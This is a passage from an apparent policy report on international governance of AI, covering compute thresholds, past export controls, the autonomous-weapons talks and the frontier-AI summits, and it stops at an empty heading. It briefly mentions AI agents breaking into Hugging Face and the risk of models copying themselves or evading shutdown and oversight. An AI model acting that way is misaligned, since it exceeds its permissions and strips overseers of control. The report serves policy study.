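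*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) is the source of the figure of 6. The paper puts 179 models on one scale of capability, then uses three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with a single recipe, to measure how much capability rises with compute alone. It attributes the leading models' additional gains to better methods. Its central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year, but estimates based on the three families range from 1 to 50. The poorer actor never catches up at g = 1 but does so in 14 months at g = 50.

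The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favours halting frontier AI. It finds that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. The analysis covers models from 2023 to 2025, counts improvements made after the main training run, and fits a line to the models that did the most with the least compute. The estimate is probably too high, because newer models may have seen more of the test questions in training, and some use extra computation when they answer, which the measure leaves out.

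The value of g is poorly known. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, relaxing some statistical assumptions could shift certain estimates by nearly a factor of ten. g may also depend on the size of the training run. In experiments reported in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), much of the gain appeared only in large runs. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, a tiny amount, ten years of better methods might have cut the compute needed by only a factor of 20, less than chips improved over the same period. The formula may therefore overstate what a hobbyist can do. It should be less misleading for a company or a mid-sized state, whose training runs are many millions of times larger.

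Compute budgets do grow, partly because a dollar buys more computation each year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts this improvement at a factor of about 1.3 a year, which alone cuts the wait from 4.2 years to 3.4 with g = 3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that frontier developers' largest training runs grow about fivefold each year. A follower that matched this pace would close a hundredfold gap in 1.7 years even at g = 3.

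Epoch AI's data allow a rough check of the formula. The Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.5, published in January 2026, scores 148 on the index. OpenAI's GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, scores 150, which is within the margin of error. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took about an eleventh of GPT-5's training compute, though it labels the figure for GPT-5 speculative. The formula predicts a delay of 2.2 years at g = 3 and more than ten months at g = 16. One pair of models proves little, and tuning to benchmarks could explain part of the discrepancy, as could distillation. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate because a model trained on another's answers also benefits from the compute used to train that other model, which isn't counted in its own total. The delay will often be shorter than the formula predicts for actors who can distill other models,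 and longer for those who lack skilled engineers or good data.

A fixed limit of 10²⁵ FLOP would become less restrictive as algorithms improved. If efficiency tripled each year (g = 3), a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today could be matched with about 10²⁴ in two years, well below the limit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that inspectors would have to monitor more and more hardware over time, or a great deal of it from the start.

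### Do defenders stay ahead?

By the time other actors reach the current frontier, the leading developers will have moved past it. Pilz and colleagues separate two effects of cheaper training. The access effect lets more actors reach a given level of performance. The performance effect gives every actor more performance for the same money, so whoever spends most is still ahead. When a criminal group can train or download a model that breaks into networks, the leading companies should have a better one, and they could already have used it to find and repair the weaknesses. They can also run many more copies. On this view, a government that uses the interval well does not need to stop diffusion. AISI likewise describes the open-weight lag as preparation time for defenders.

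This is a good argument for some capabilities, but Pilz and colleagues identify two cases where it stops applying. If performance reaches a ceiling, the others catch up with the leaders. Some fields also favour the attacker however good the defender's model is. A very capable protein-prediction model, for example, may not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one. For such cases, they want governments to prepare ways of restricting the spread early.

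In cyber security, where the argument ought to work best, defenders have two further problems. The first is the delay between writing a fix and installing it. A better model does not help a hospital that takes months to install an update. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could take Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users and turn them into working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each. Firefox's engineers had already found and repaired these flaws, and the public fixes revealed where they were.

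ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face Hack* notes that American companies restrict their strongest cyber models to a few hundred approved organisations, and nobody can know in advance which organisations attackers will choose. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to defend itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, takes this as proof that open models protect people. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, a critic named Papadatos says the claim is overstated because criminals adapt faster than most of their victims. Both can be right, because an open model is most useful to a defender who lacks access to anything better and has the staff to use it. That was true of Hugging Face but is not true of most hospitals.

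Some officials seem to have given up on containment in this field. In June 2026 the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of English-speaking countries, urged organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reads this as an admission that nobody can now keep these capabilities from malicious users.

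The other half of the reply is that chip production is concentrated. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced AI processors, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML can build. As long as that remains so, few actors can train a frontier model, and anyone with only a handful of chips, such as a group that has stolen a model, can run only a few copies of it. Concentrated production gives no protection where a single successful use would be enough, as with advice on building a biological weapon.

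### Three earlier attempts to control software

Until 1996 the United States kept strong encryption software on the same export list as tanks and missiles. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon appeared abroad. The federal government investigated him for three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charges. Export rules did not cover printed books, so his supporters printed the program's source code, carried the books to Europe and scanned the pages to rebuild the program.

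To export encryption products easily, American companies had to limit keys to 40 bits. In 1995 a French researcher broke one such key in eight days using spare time on about 120 computers. By 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. American firms complained that the limits reduced their sales without making anyone safer. In May 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that the controls on source code violated freedom of speech, though it later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. In January 2000 the US government let companies export ordinary commercial products with keys of any length after a single review.

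The export controls probably delayed strong encryption for ordinary users by years, because many firms sold one weak version everywhere rather than maintain two. They slowed the companies that obeyed them, including those whose customers were no threat, but hardly affected anyone determined to get the software. The weak versions also remained in use after the policy ended. In 2015 researchers found that many web servers still accepted the old export-grade keys, which let attackers force connections to use them.

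Encryption is close to the worst case for a regime because one talented person could write the program at home, whereas nobody can train a frontier model that way. Once a developer has published a model's weights, however, a government that wants to stop them spreading is in roughly the same position as the American government was with PGP.

**Intrusion software.** The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of about forty states that agree by consensus on lists of sensitive exports, which each state then controls through its own law. Its members include Russia but not China or Israel. In December 2013, after reports that European companies had sold surveillance tools to governments that used them on dissidents, the members added controls related to "intrusion software", meaning software designed to evade a computer's defences and extract data or take control. The drafters tried to limit the controls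 by covering the systems for creating, delivering and operating this software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself.

Security researchers objected as soon as the US Commerce Department proposed its version in May 2015. They write attacks to show that a flaw is real, and they send them to colleagues and software makers in other countries. Under the proposal, many of these messages would have needed a licence. Google said it might have to apply for tens of thousands. Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a hacking contest in Japan that year because it was unsure of the legal position. The department abandoned the draft, and American negotiators went back to Wassenaar. In December 2017 the members exempted the disclosure of vulnerabilities and the response to cyber incidents, and narrowed the wording on operation to "command and control". The United States issued its rule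 in October 2021, almost eight years after the original decision.

The revised control does give a licensing officer grounds to refuse a sale to an abusive police force, and Italy withdrew the general export licence of the spyware vendor Hacking Team in 2016. But by then someone had broken into the company and posted its internal files, including its source code, and criminals were using its attacks within days of the leak. For AI, the researchers' objection matters more than the delay. A model that finds flaws for an attacker also finds them for the engineer who fixes them, so a rule that restricts the capability restricts both unless it distinguishes them by purpose or by user.

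The Pall Mall Process, which Britain and France launched in London in February 2024, takes a different approach by targeting the market for commercial hacking tools rather than the technology. More than twenty governments signed the opening declaration, along with technology companies including Google, Meta and Microsoft. Israel, home of the best-known spyware company, NSO Group, did not sign. In April 2025 a group of states backed a voluntary code of practice that asks governments to regulate vendors, set conditions on their own purchases and hold abusers to account.

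The approach makes some sense because most of the best tools come from firms with offices, staff and government customers, all of which respond to pressure in a way that a file does not. However, it reaches only sellers who need a reputation and buyers who care about one. A comparable agreement on AI could influence how companies sell access to their models, but it would have little effect on a model that anyone can download for free.

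### What copying changes at each phase

During agenda formation, weapons campaigners could show the injuries they wanted to prevent, and governments already owned the weapons and knew roughly what they did. With AI, private companies usually discover a dangerous capability first, and governments learn of it from the companies' reports or from tests the companies permit. Companies also lobby and shape how people describe the issue, as American software firms did over encryption. If the first developer to reach a capability publishes its weights, the capability may spread around the world before any government puts it on the agenda.

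The compute needed for a given AI capability falls while diplomats negotiate, whereas landmines changed little between 1992 and 1997. The landmine ban took over six years from proposal to entry into force, and in six years at g = 3 the compute needed falls by a factor of about 700. Over the eleven years that the Non-Proliferation Treaty took, it would fall by a factor of more than 170,000, if the trend lasted that long. A numerical threshold will be out of date before it takes effect, so negotiators would do better to agree on a procedure for changing it. They will also need the consent of more countries as talks go on, because some that could not build the capability at the start can do so by the end.

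A norm cascade matters less for software than it did for landmines. Mozambique gained from the landmine ban even though China stayed out, but a country that forbids its companies to publish dangerous models gains very little if a company elsewhere publishes one. For open-weight models, every state with a developer able and willing to publish frontier models is therefore a critical state, and a hundred other signatories cannot make up for its absence. China's position is particularly strong at present because its laboratories lead in open-weight releases.

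Under weapons agreements, armies destroyed their stockpiles and inspectors counted what was left. A state cannot prove that it has deleted every copy of a file, so inspectors would do better to look for the chips needed to train and run large models. Companies would do most of the work, since they would have to guard their model weights, screen their customers and test each new model. Governments therefore need domestic laws that bind companies, including those that publish their models. The White House's voluntary framework provides for cyber risk reviews of certain closed models but, as The Next Web reports, has so far left out open ones.

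Internalisation would have to overcome the norm in favour of publishing code, which many programmers already hold. The open-weight movement draws on this norm, and openness has advantages such as privacy, low cost and independent research. Biologists also value open publication, but most accept that nobody should post instructions for making a pathogen more lethal, so a similar exception for dangerous models is possible. Researchers would need to agree on which models are dangerous, and so far they do not.

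Copying matters most after a breach. When Libya gave up its nuclear programme, American aircraft flew out its centrifuge equipment in early 2004, and inspectors could confirm that the machines were gone. Violations of weapons treaties can often end this way, with the violator back in compliance and the material secured. No one can recover published weights in this way. Even if the developer apologises and its government punishes it, the copies remain, and other states can only strengthen their defences and wait for the model to become obsolete. They can still try to protect the next model if its weights have not leaked as well.

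## Talks on autonomous weapons, 2013 to 2026

No treaty yet restricts an AI capability. Governments have come closest with autonomous weapon systems, which select and attack targets without further human action once someone activates them. *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (News, 2026) notes that this category excludes drones whose operators choose every target and includes some weapons that use no AI. Israel's Harpy, for example, has been able since about 1990 to circle an area until it detects a radar and then dive into the radar.

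### How the issue reached Geneva

In April 2013 Christof Heyns, a South African law professor who reported to the UN on unlawful killings, urged governments to stop testing, making and using "lethal autonomous robotics" until they had agreed on rules. Human Rights Watch and other groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots that month. Heyns had addressed the UN's Human Rights Council, but in November governments took the issue to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose meetings include military experts.

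The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty to which the parties add protocols, each on one kind of weapon. They banned blinding lasers in 1995 and settled for modest limits on landmines in 1996. The CCW's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single objection defeats a proposal. A protocol binds only the states that accept it, so a state that disliked one could let the others adopt it and then decline to ratify. Governments object anyway, because a protocol would affect what their allies buy and give critics a standard to hold them to.

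Informal meetings began in May 2014, and a formal group of experts first met in 2017. In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven non-binding principles, including that humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. At their 2021 review conference, they failed to agree to negotiate a treaty. In 2023 they gave the experts until 2026 to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (mandate reprinted in UN, 2025). Because this wording left open whether the instrument would be a treaty, states that wanted one and states that opposed one could work on the same draft.

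### What the two-tier approach would ban and regulate

Most of the drafting has followed a two-tier approach, which prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has proposed one of the clearest versions, which would ban weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict and weapons that target people. Militaries could keep other autonomous weapons, such as those that defend a ship against missiles, but could aim them only at military objects. They would also have to limit how long and over what area the weapons operate, keep them away from civilians, and have them supervised by someone who can switch them off. The campaign, now called Stop Killer Robots, would also ban any system that humans cannot meaningfully control.

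Governments disagree mainly about how much the upper tier should ban. Humanitarian law already forbids weapons that soldiers cannot direct at a specific military target. The United States and several allies have favoured a narrow version, in which the protocol would ban only autonomous weapons that break this law. The ICRC's version would create new law by banning even a machine that reliably recognised enemy soldiers and shot only them.

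The experts also argued about how to describe human control. In early 2026, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, some participants complained that the draft no longer included previously agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability. The Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, asked delegations not to introduce new ideas because his mandate was running out.

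They made more progress on the definition. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's working draft from that December, characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention in those tasks. The draft stated that no part of it was settled until all of it was. The group settled the text on 5 September 2026, and AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described it as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. The United States, Russia and Israel all joined the consensus.

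### The votes in New York

Austria has meanwhile led a series of resolutions at the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. A draft goes to the First Committee, where every UN member can vote on disarmament matters, and then to the full Assembly some weeks later. The table lists votes for, votes against and abstentions.

| Year | First Committee | Full Assembly |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 |
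| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 |
| 2026 | 163 in favour | – |

The committee voted in October 2026, and the full Assembly usually votes in December. Small differences between the two totals mean little, because they partly reflect which states were present. For example, *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* explains that the rise from 161 to 166 in 2024 came from five countries, including Botswana and Grenada, whose yes votes were recorded only in the Assembly.

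Support for the UN General Assembly's resolutions has held steady as they have called for more. The first requested little more than a report on governments' views. By 2025, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* was calling on the CCW to complete its work "with a view to future negotiations". The ICRC describes the 2026 text as a call to negotiate an instrument.

Opposition to the resolution on autonomous weapons has changed more. In 2023 Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against it in committee, and eight countries abstained, including China, Israel and Turkey, according to the UN's summary of the meeting. The United States voted in favour in 2023 and 2024, then against in 2025. It also switched from supporting to opposing a separate resolution on military AI in general. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes the American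 delegation as saying that the text risked starting down a path towards global governance of the technology.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW holds a review conference every five years, so campaigners treated the one that opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 as the best chance to turn the experts' text into a treaty. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the parties start negotiations. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaign groups asked for a one-year mandate.

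Delegates spent much of the week on procedure. Russia objected to the European Union's speaking rights and blocked the opening session. Tariq Rauf, a former IAEA official interviewed in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026), said that the conference never formally adopted its agenda or rules of procedure and that delegates did all their business that week informally. They therefore never conducted the convention review they had come for.

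After four in the morning on Saturday 21 November, the parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapon systems during 2027 and 2028. The experts will also recommend its legal status, which could be that of a binding protocol. Nearly 100 states had wanted negotiations on binding rules. The United States, Russia and Israel were the main opponents, according to ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) and other reports. ABC Color also reports that the parties opened "formal negotiations", but some delegations refused to accept that term. The conference's president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, said this was why the text uses a different verb. Rauf adds that Russia insisted on removing a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions".

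The new mandate goes further than the previous one because the experts must now produce an instrument and not only elements of one. An "instrument" can be a treaty, a political declaration or a code of conduct, and the choice of that noun probably matters more than the mandate's verb. In 2019 the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime and adopted one five years later, but that mandate specified a convention. The parties left open until 2028 whether the instrument on autonomous weapons will be binding, which weapons it will ban, if any, and how much human control it will require. Any party can still block the result.

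Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said states could still agree on a binding instrument. She also conceded that Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted them to conclude one by the end of 2026 (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down. Thöni said the next two years would clarify which weapons states can prohibit under humanitarian law and which they can only regulate. If the experts interpret their task that way, the upper tier will be closer to the American version than to the ICRC's.

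### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, while the Geneva conference was in session, and reached an understanding that humans should be involved in military decisions. The understanding is known from US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent's account to CNBC the next day and from a more general Chinese readout. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes two versions from Bessent. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that both sides agree "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

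The broader reading would rule out autonomous weapons altogether, since choosing whom to attack is a military decision. The narrower reading would let a general order an offensive and leave thousands of drones to find their own targets. The narrower reading fits better with American conduct in Geneva, where US diplomats were resisting binding rules that same week.

In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi made a much narrower but clearer statement, that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included it in their published accounts of the meeting. Neither leader had to give up much, because neither is likely to want a machine to make that decision for him. The statement does not cover the use of AI in early warning systems or in the advice a president receives during a crisis, which could push a leader towards a launch even with a human still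 making the decision.

Mexico took up that wider problem at the UN in 2025 with a resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications. The First Committee adopted it by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* lists France, Israel, North Korea and Russia among the opponents. So nuclear powers that might accept a statement about the final decision to use nuclear weapons were unwilling to have other states discuss the systems behind that decision.

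### The military AI summits

The Netherlands and South Korea started a third set of talks, a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The summits cover all military AI, including intelligence analysis and logistics. They produce political texts that are not legally binding and that any attending government may endorse.

| Summit | Text | Endorsements | United States | China |
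|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to action | about 60 | yes | yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for action | about 60 | yes | no |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | List of 20 principles | 35 | no | no |

Of the two earlier texts, China endorsed the 2023 call to action but declined the 2024 blueprint, although some reports say it stayed out of both. Among other things, the blueprint asked states to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. China agreed to a version of that idea with Biden two months later, so it probably did not object only to the content.

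About 85 states attended the summit in A Coruña, Spain, but only 35 endorsed its text, down from 60 for an earlier text. Delegates partly blamed tension between the United States and its European allies, which made some governments reluctant to sign until they knew Washington's position. The text had also become more specific, with principles on chains of command, risk assessment and testing. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised the process, said that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies even without a legal obligation. If she is right, part of the drop came from states that had endorsed the earlier text because it committed them to very little.

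### Why broad support has not produced a treaty

Finnemore and Sikkink's rule of thumb is that a norm starts to cascade once about a third of states have adopted it, or about 64 of the UN's 193 members. The 2026 resolution had the support of 163 states, and about three quarters of the CCW's parties wanted to negotiate binding rules. Support passed the threshold long ago by either count, but no treaty has followed.

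In a cascade, states should join in growing numbers, but 164 states voted in favour in the committee in 2023 and 163 did in 2026. Nearly every state willing to support the norm with a vote did so at once, and the rest have not followed. One could defend the theory by saying that a vote in New York is not adoption, since a government gives up nothing by asking for negotiations, particularly if it owns no such weapons and expects Russia to block the talks. But the landmine campaign's 60 supporters in May 1997 had not adopted anything either when the ban gathered speed.

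Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) mainly blames the CCW's consensus rule for the lack of a treaty, and says India, Israel, Russia and the United States have exploited it. The rule explains why the CCW has no protocol on autonomous weapons, but not why there is no treaty at all, because the majority could have negotiated one elsewhere at any time since 2014. The CCW also adopted its laser protocol under the same rule, once the Pentagon had changed its position.

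**A vague definition.** The lack of an agreed definition was not what kept governments from supporting binding rules. All 128 parties accepted a definition in the September text, and eleven weeks later the governments that had opposed binding rules still opposed them. For years before that, opponents could fairly say that nobody knew what the talks were about, and this is still partly true. Mother Jones reports that many drones in Ukraine have AI that takes control for the last 500 metres of an attack. A human selects the target if the pilot picks out a tank and the drone only follows it, but not if the drone may switch to a better target on the way. The two drones may look identical and differ only in their software.

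Blinding lasers were easier to ban than autonomous weapons because no army had come to depend on them. Drones have made tanks and helicopters largely obsolete at the front in Ukraine, according to a New York Times report that Deen cites. Governments watching this war will not want to give up autonomous drones, especially since autonomy lets a drone keep flying when the enemy jams its radio link. So far, however, drones that strike independently have appeared only in select instances, according to activists in AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. The war did not create the opposition to a treaty, since the United States and Russia were already resisting one in 2021, before Russia's full-scale invasion, but it has probably strengthened that opposition and made it more difficult for smaller states to argue with.

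The remaining explanation, that critical states are missing, seems the best. Most of the governments with the most advanced military AI oppose binding rules or avoid committing themselves. China is harder to place. It has said since 2018 that it would support a ban on the use of fully autonomous weapons, but it defines them so narrowly, as systems that nobody can stop once they start, that the ban would cover almost no weapons an army would want.

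The absence of these states also matters more than it did for landmines, because the landmine ban helped its members even when other states stayed out. A country that renounces autonomous weapons gains no protection from an enemy that keeps them, and may be at a disadvantage. The talks also require consensus, so a few key states can block an agreement.

### Leaving the CCW or staying

Supporters of a treaty could negotiate with whichever states are willing, as Canada did on landmines in 1996. Norway did the same for cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. After the CCW failed to agree on them in 2006, Norway opened its own talks in Oslo a few months later, and 107 states adopted a ban in May 2008. Supporters of autonomous weapons rules could also go through the General Assembly, where a two-thirds majority would be enough and they have far more than that.

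The case for moving the talks out of the CCW is that it will probably never produce strong rules. It has spent thirteen years on the issue, and Russia has shown that it can block even the adoption of an agenda. A treaty among willing countries could contain the ICRC's full upper tier, including the ban on targeting people. It could also forbid members to sell components or help others use the weapons, which would matter if countries that make sensors and chips joined. Any later use of such a weapon could then be described as something a treaty bans. Autonomous weapons may also spread to armed groups and criminals, which is another reason to act quickly and should concern the great powers too. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, told NPR that such weapons are already easy to buy or build.

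But outside treaties have a mixed record when the major users stay away. The United States sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023, fifteen years after a treaty banned them, and neither country had joined that treaty. In 2017, 122 states adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

Those who want to stay in the CCW can also point to the rules on landmines it adopted in 1996. The rules disappointed campaigners, but they bind the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel, none of which joined the full ban. They require these states to record and mark certain minefields and prohibit mines that a metal detector cannot find. A weak protocol on autonomous weapons might similarly bind states that would not join a strong treaty. The CCW is also the only forum where those states have accepted a common definition, and walking out now would give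 them an excuse to abandon it.

The full ban on mines came nineteen months after the mine rules, so states do not have to choose one route permanently. The sensible course for the majority is to use the two years in Geneva while preparing a conference elsewhere, because opponents have little reason to compromise if they expect the talks to be extended again. Rauf thinks that the most committed states are increasingly prepared to move, and that whether they do will depend on what the CCW produces by 2028. They would still need a government to organise and pay for the effort. Austria is the obvious candidate, since it leads the UN resolutions and hosted a large conference on autonomous weapons in Vienna in 2024, but it has not yet invited anyone to sign a treaty.

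## International steps on frontier AI, 2023 to 2026

Governments have worked on frontier models through summits, UN bodies, one European treaty and, since September 2026, a dialogue between the United States and China. Unlike the talks on autonomous weapons, this work has no parent treaty, expert group or working description of the technology in question.

### From Bletchley to Delhi

Britain held the first summit, at Bletchley Park, in November 2023. Twenty-eight states and the European Union declared that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and named cyberattacks and biotechnology as particular concerns. They promised to study the risks together and left each government to choose its own policies. In Young's terms this was agenda formation. It mattered mostly because the United States and China, the two most obviously critical states, accepted the same description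 of the problem.

The Seoul summit of May 2024 came closer to a negotiation. Ministers from 27 states and the EU singled out models that could help non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, and models able to evade human oversight. They agreed to work on thresholds at which such risks would become severe, and to develop proposals to discuss before the next summit. China took part but did not sign. Sixteen companies made separate safety pledges.

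The next summit, in Paris in February 2025, did not agree on any thresholds. The French hosts had renamed the event the AI Action Summit, and President Macron used it to announce €109 billion of investment in French AI. US Vice-President JD Vance told delegates he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. About 60 states, including China and India, endorsed the final statement, but the United States and Britain refused. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect*, reports that many attendees found the summit more of a trade show than a forum for managing AI.

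India called its February 2026 summit the AI Impact Summit and focused it on access and development. More than 80 states endorsed the declaration, this time including the United States and Britain. Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, said there that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. It could still endorse the declaration because the measures in it were all voluntary.

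The number of endorsements roughly tripled between Bletchley and Delhi, while the texts covered dangerous capabilities less and less. Endorsements grew partly because Britain had invited few countries. The summits have no secretariat to carry unfinished work from one meeting to the next. Each host picks the name and the agenda, which is probably why nobody had to explain what became of the Seoul thresholds. Switzerland will choose the name and agenda for the next summit, due in Geneva in June 2027.

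### The institutes and the scientific report

Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes at the time of the Bletchley summit, and other governments followed. In February 2025, days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on crime and national security and would not focus on bias. That June, the US Commerce Department turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Ten members had formed an international network of such institutes in November 2024, and they dropped "safety" from its name a year later.

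Chesterman treats the renaming as part of a "whiplash" in how governments respond to AI. The retreat on dangerous capabilities was smaller than it looks. In the summer of 2026, both renamed institutes assessed the hacking capabilities of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and published their findings, the kind of work they were set up to do. Neither institute has ever had the authority to stop a release.

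The Bletchley governments also commissioned the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the evidence chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, and about 30 countries nominated members of its advisory panel. The report makes no policy recommendations. The United States backed the first full edition, in January 2025, but not the second.

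Such a report could help build what Haas calls an epistemic community, a group of experts who share beliefs about causes. But Bengio's contributors disagree about how likely people are to lose control of AI systems. They agree more about the misuse of AI in biology and hacking. If Haas is right about how experts influence governments, governments should find it easier to reach an agreement on misuse than on loss of control.

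### The United Nations and the fear of losing access

The United Nations acted later, and with far more countries taking part. In September 2024 its members adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding text in which they promised to set up a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI. Chesterman, who had been principal researcher for the UN's advisory body on AI, recalls that there was no appetite for anything more ambitious, and no money for it.

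The UN General Assembly set the terms for the expert panel and the Global Dialogue in August 2025, and excluded military AI from the mandate. The panel's forty experts serve in a personal capacity and write an annual report that may inform policy but not prescribe it. The Assembly scheduled the Dialogue's first two sessions for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. It approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against.

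Many developing countries prefer the UN because they had no part in the alternatives. According to a UN estimate that Chesterman cites, only the G7 members had joined all seven of the most important AI initiatives by 2024, while about a hundred states had joined none. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, who helped negotiate the compact, told the journalist Mark Leon Goldberg that Western governments and campaigners had first treated AI as a human rights question, while developing countries wanted to talk about growth, skills and access. When safety came up, some of them suspected another Non-Proliferation Treaty and asked, "Are you framing safety as a way to prevent access?"

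The suspicion has some basis. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let five states keep nuclear weapons while barring its other members from acquiring them. A cap on training compute could similarly let whoever had already trained the largest models keep them while preventing others from catching up. The US government already uses chip exports as a policy tool. A ban on publishing the weights of dangerous models would also most hurt people who cannot pay for closed models.

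But a rule that covered only the few largest training runs would hardly affect a clinic in Nairobi that uses AI to read X-rays. The clinic also has more to lose than a hospital in Boston from a cyberattack or an engineered epidemic, because its defences are weaker. Dwan sees governments moving towards a consensus that they need to discuss safety, which she calls very new. If the nuclear precedent holds, they will want something in exchange, and the Indian summit's emphasis suggests it might be access.

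### One treaty and its exclusions

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, has produced the only binding text. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States, Britain, Israel and the EU signed on the first day. It takes effect once five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it. Parties must ensure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout their use. They must also assess whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban, though each party decides for itself.

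The convention excludes most of the activities that concern this report. It does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. Parties may either apply its obligations directly to private companies or take "other appropriate measures", a compromise made because the United States resisted covering the private sector. The convention also excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights.

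The research exemption matters most for frontier models, because a dangerous capability may first do harm during a developer's own tests. China took no part in the treaty. Negotiators completed it in less than two years, but they did so by writing duties that most signatories could meet under their existing law.

### The call for red lines

In September 2025 the journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the opening of the UN General Assembly's annual session. More than 200 people and 70 organisations had signed, including ten Nobel laureates, the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, former heads of state, and Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that no AI system or user may cross, with robust enforcement.

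The signatories gave examples of prohibitions rather than committing to a fixed list. Some examples concern uses of AI, such as giving it command of nuclear weapons, letting it kill without human control, mass surveillance, and impersonating people. Others concern the systems themselves, which should not copy themselves without permission, help anyone build weapons of mass destruction, or run when people cannot shut them down at once. A government can obey a rule on nuclear command by deciding to, but it could enforce a rule against self-copying only with tests that reliably show whether a model can copy itself. Matthijs Maas, whose book Chesterman reviews, finds that bans of this kind have worked better in the past than bans on techniques, though their drafters still have to specify the harm.

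As of early December 2026, no government has agreed to such a set of limits, and the deadline will pass. The experts on autonomous weapons have until 2028. Chesterman still names the lack of red lines, especially for AI that nobody could control or contain, as the main gap in global AI governance.

The red lines call's fifteen-month deadline was very short. The weapons agreements discussed earlier took at least three years from proposal to entry into force. Canada's short deadline for the landmine ban worked, but its foreign minister could host the talks himself, and the treaty was worth having without the great powers. The signatories of the red lines call had neither advantage. They are norm entrepreneurs in the first stage of the norm life cycle, and no state has yet hosted treaty talks for them as Canada did for the landmine campaign.

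More than 30 political leaders have since endorsed a call for closer coordination and an international AI agency, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), a summary of a commentary by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr. LaForge and Orr want countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the members of the EU to arrive at the Geneva summit with a common safety agenda and clear red lines, which in effect moves the deadline to June 2027.

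### The incidents of summer 2026

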